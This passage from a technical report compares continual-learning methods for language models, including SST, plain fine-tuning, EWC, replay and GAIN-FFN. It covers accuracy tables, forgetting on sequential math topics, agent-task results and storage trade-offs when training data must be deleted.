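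Liu and colleagues trained two models of 3 billion weights on four mathematics topics in turn: algebra, counting and probability, geometry, and intermediate algebra. The table gives accuracy at the end, in per cent. The figures for the newest topic follow from the published averages:

| Model and training | All four topics | Newest topic | Five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, original | 26.3 | 9.2 | 74.8 |
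| Qwen 2.5, plain fine-tuning | 20.0 | 13.8 | 58.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, SST | 25.1 | 15.1 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.2, original | 8.7 | 9.6 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.2, plain fine-tuning | 20.3 | 12.4 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.2, SST | 22.8 | 17.0 | 72.3 |

SST beat plain fine-tuning on every measure, including performance on the newest topic, so there is no sign of saturation there. For Qwen, though, the best choice would have been no adaptation. The adapted model was still worse than the original on the four topics it had just studied, and its accuracy on a separate set of school mathematics problems fell from 63.0% to 39.2% with SST and to 7.6% with plain fine-tuning.

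The most striking published result is that SST cut Qwen's average forgetting from 42.4 points with plain fine-tuning to 7.1. These figures imply that on the first three topics, where the original model scored 32%, scores peaked at an average of about 64% with plain fine-tuning and about 36% with SST. Unless the figures contain an error, the model learned those topics far better with plain fine-tuning before losing them, and it forgot little with SST partly because it had learned little. With Llama, where both methods peaked at similar levels, forgetting hardly differed (4.4 points against 4.1).

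Liu and colleagues combined SST with reinforcement learning on three agent tasks: household chores in a text simulation, online shopping, and answering questions by searching. The average final score rose from 73.0% to 78.8% for Qwen and from 74.5% to 77.8% for Llama. Forgetting averaged only 1.5 points with plain reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came from better learning.

Liu and colleagues also compared SST with replay and with an equal penalty on all weights, but not with EWC. SST did as well or better on the four topics, and its advantage was largest on related topics that were not in the training sequence. The method needs worked solutions and a model that can describe them well, and every training example requires extra text generation. It should also suit domains that share procedures, as mathematics topics do, much better than domains that differ in usage. When a statute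 and an e-mail need different translations of "Anlage", for example, the model must learn a fact about usage and has no procedure to reuse.

### When a team can keep nothing

If a contract requires a team to delete each customer's text, the adapted model must not grow, and another company did the pre-training, the team cannot use stored examples, separate updates for each domain or, probably, flatter pre-training. It can still use plain EWC, and Yao and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence for doing so. With λ = 1,000, EWC prevented most of the damage to earlier domains and barely reduced learning. With λ = 10,000, it prevented all of the damage but reduced learning by 2.8 points.

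They estimated the Fisher information from only 64 sequences per domain, few enough for a team to process before deleting the text. A more elaborate method, in which Yao and colleagues gave each domain its own rank-1 update and froze it afterwards, did not do better. With the same total number of parameters, its final results on earlier domains were 4.1% worse than the original model's.

The team would still have to choose λ without the old text, though here any value between 1,000 and 10,000 would probably have been much better than no penalty. GAIN-FFN meets the same conditions and doesn't require knowing where one domain ends and the next begins, but at its default setting the model learns less than it does with EWC at either of those values. Penalties on the weights work badly when the new material is very different from the old, as the biographies and the attempt to add French showed.

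Replay takes less storage than EWC in this setting. For the low-rank update, EWC's old values and Fisher information take up about 3 megabytes at two bytes per number, while the replay buffer, which did much better, takes up about one. A team that is allowed to keep 16 sequences from each domain should keep them for replay.
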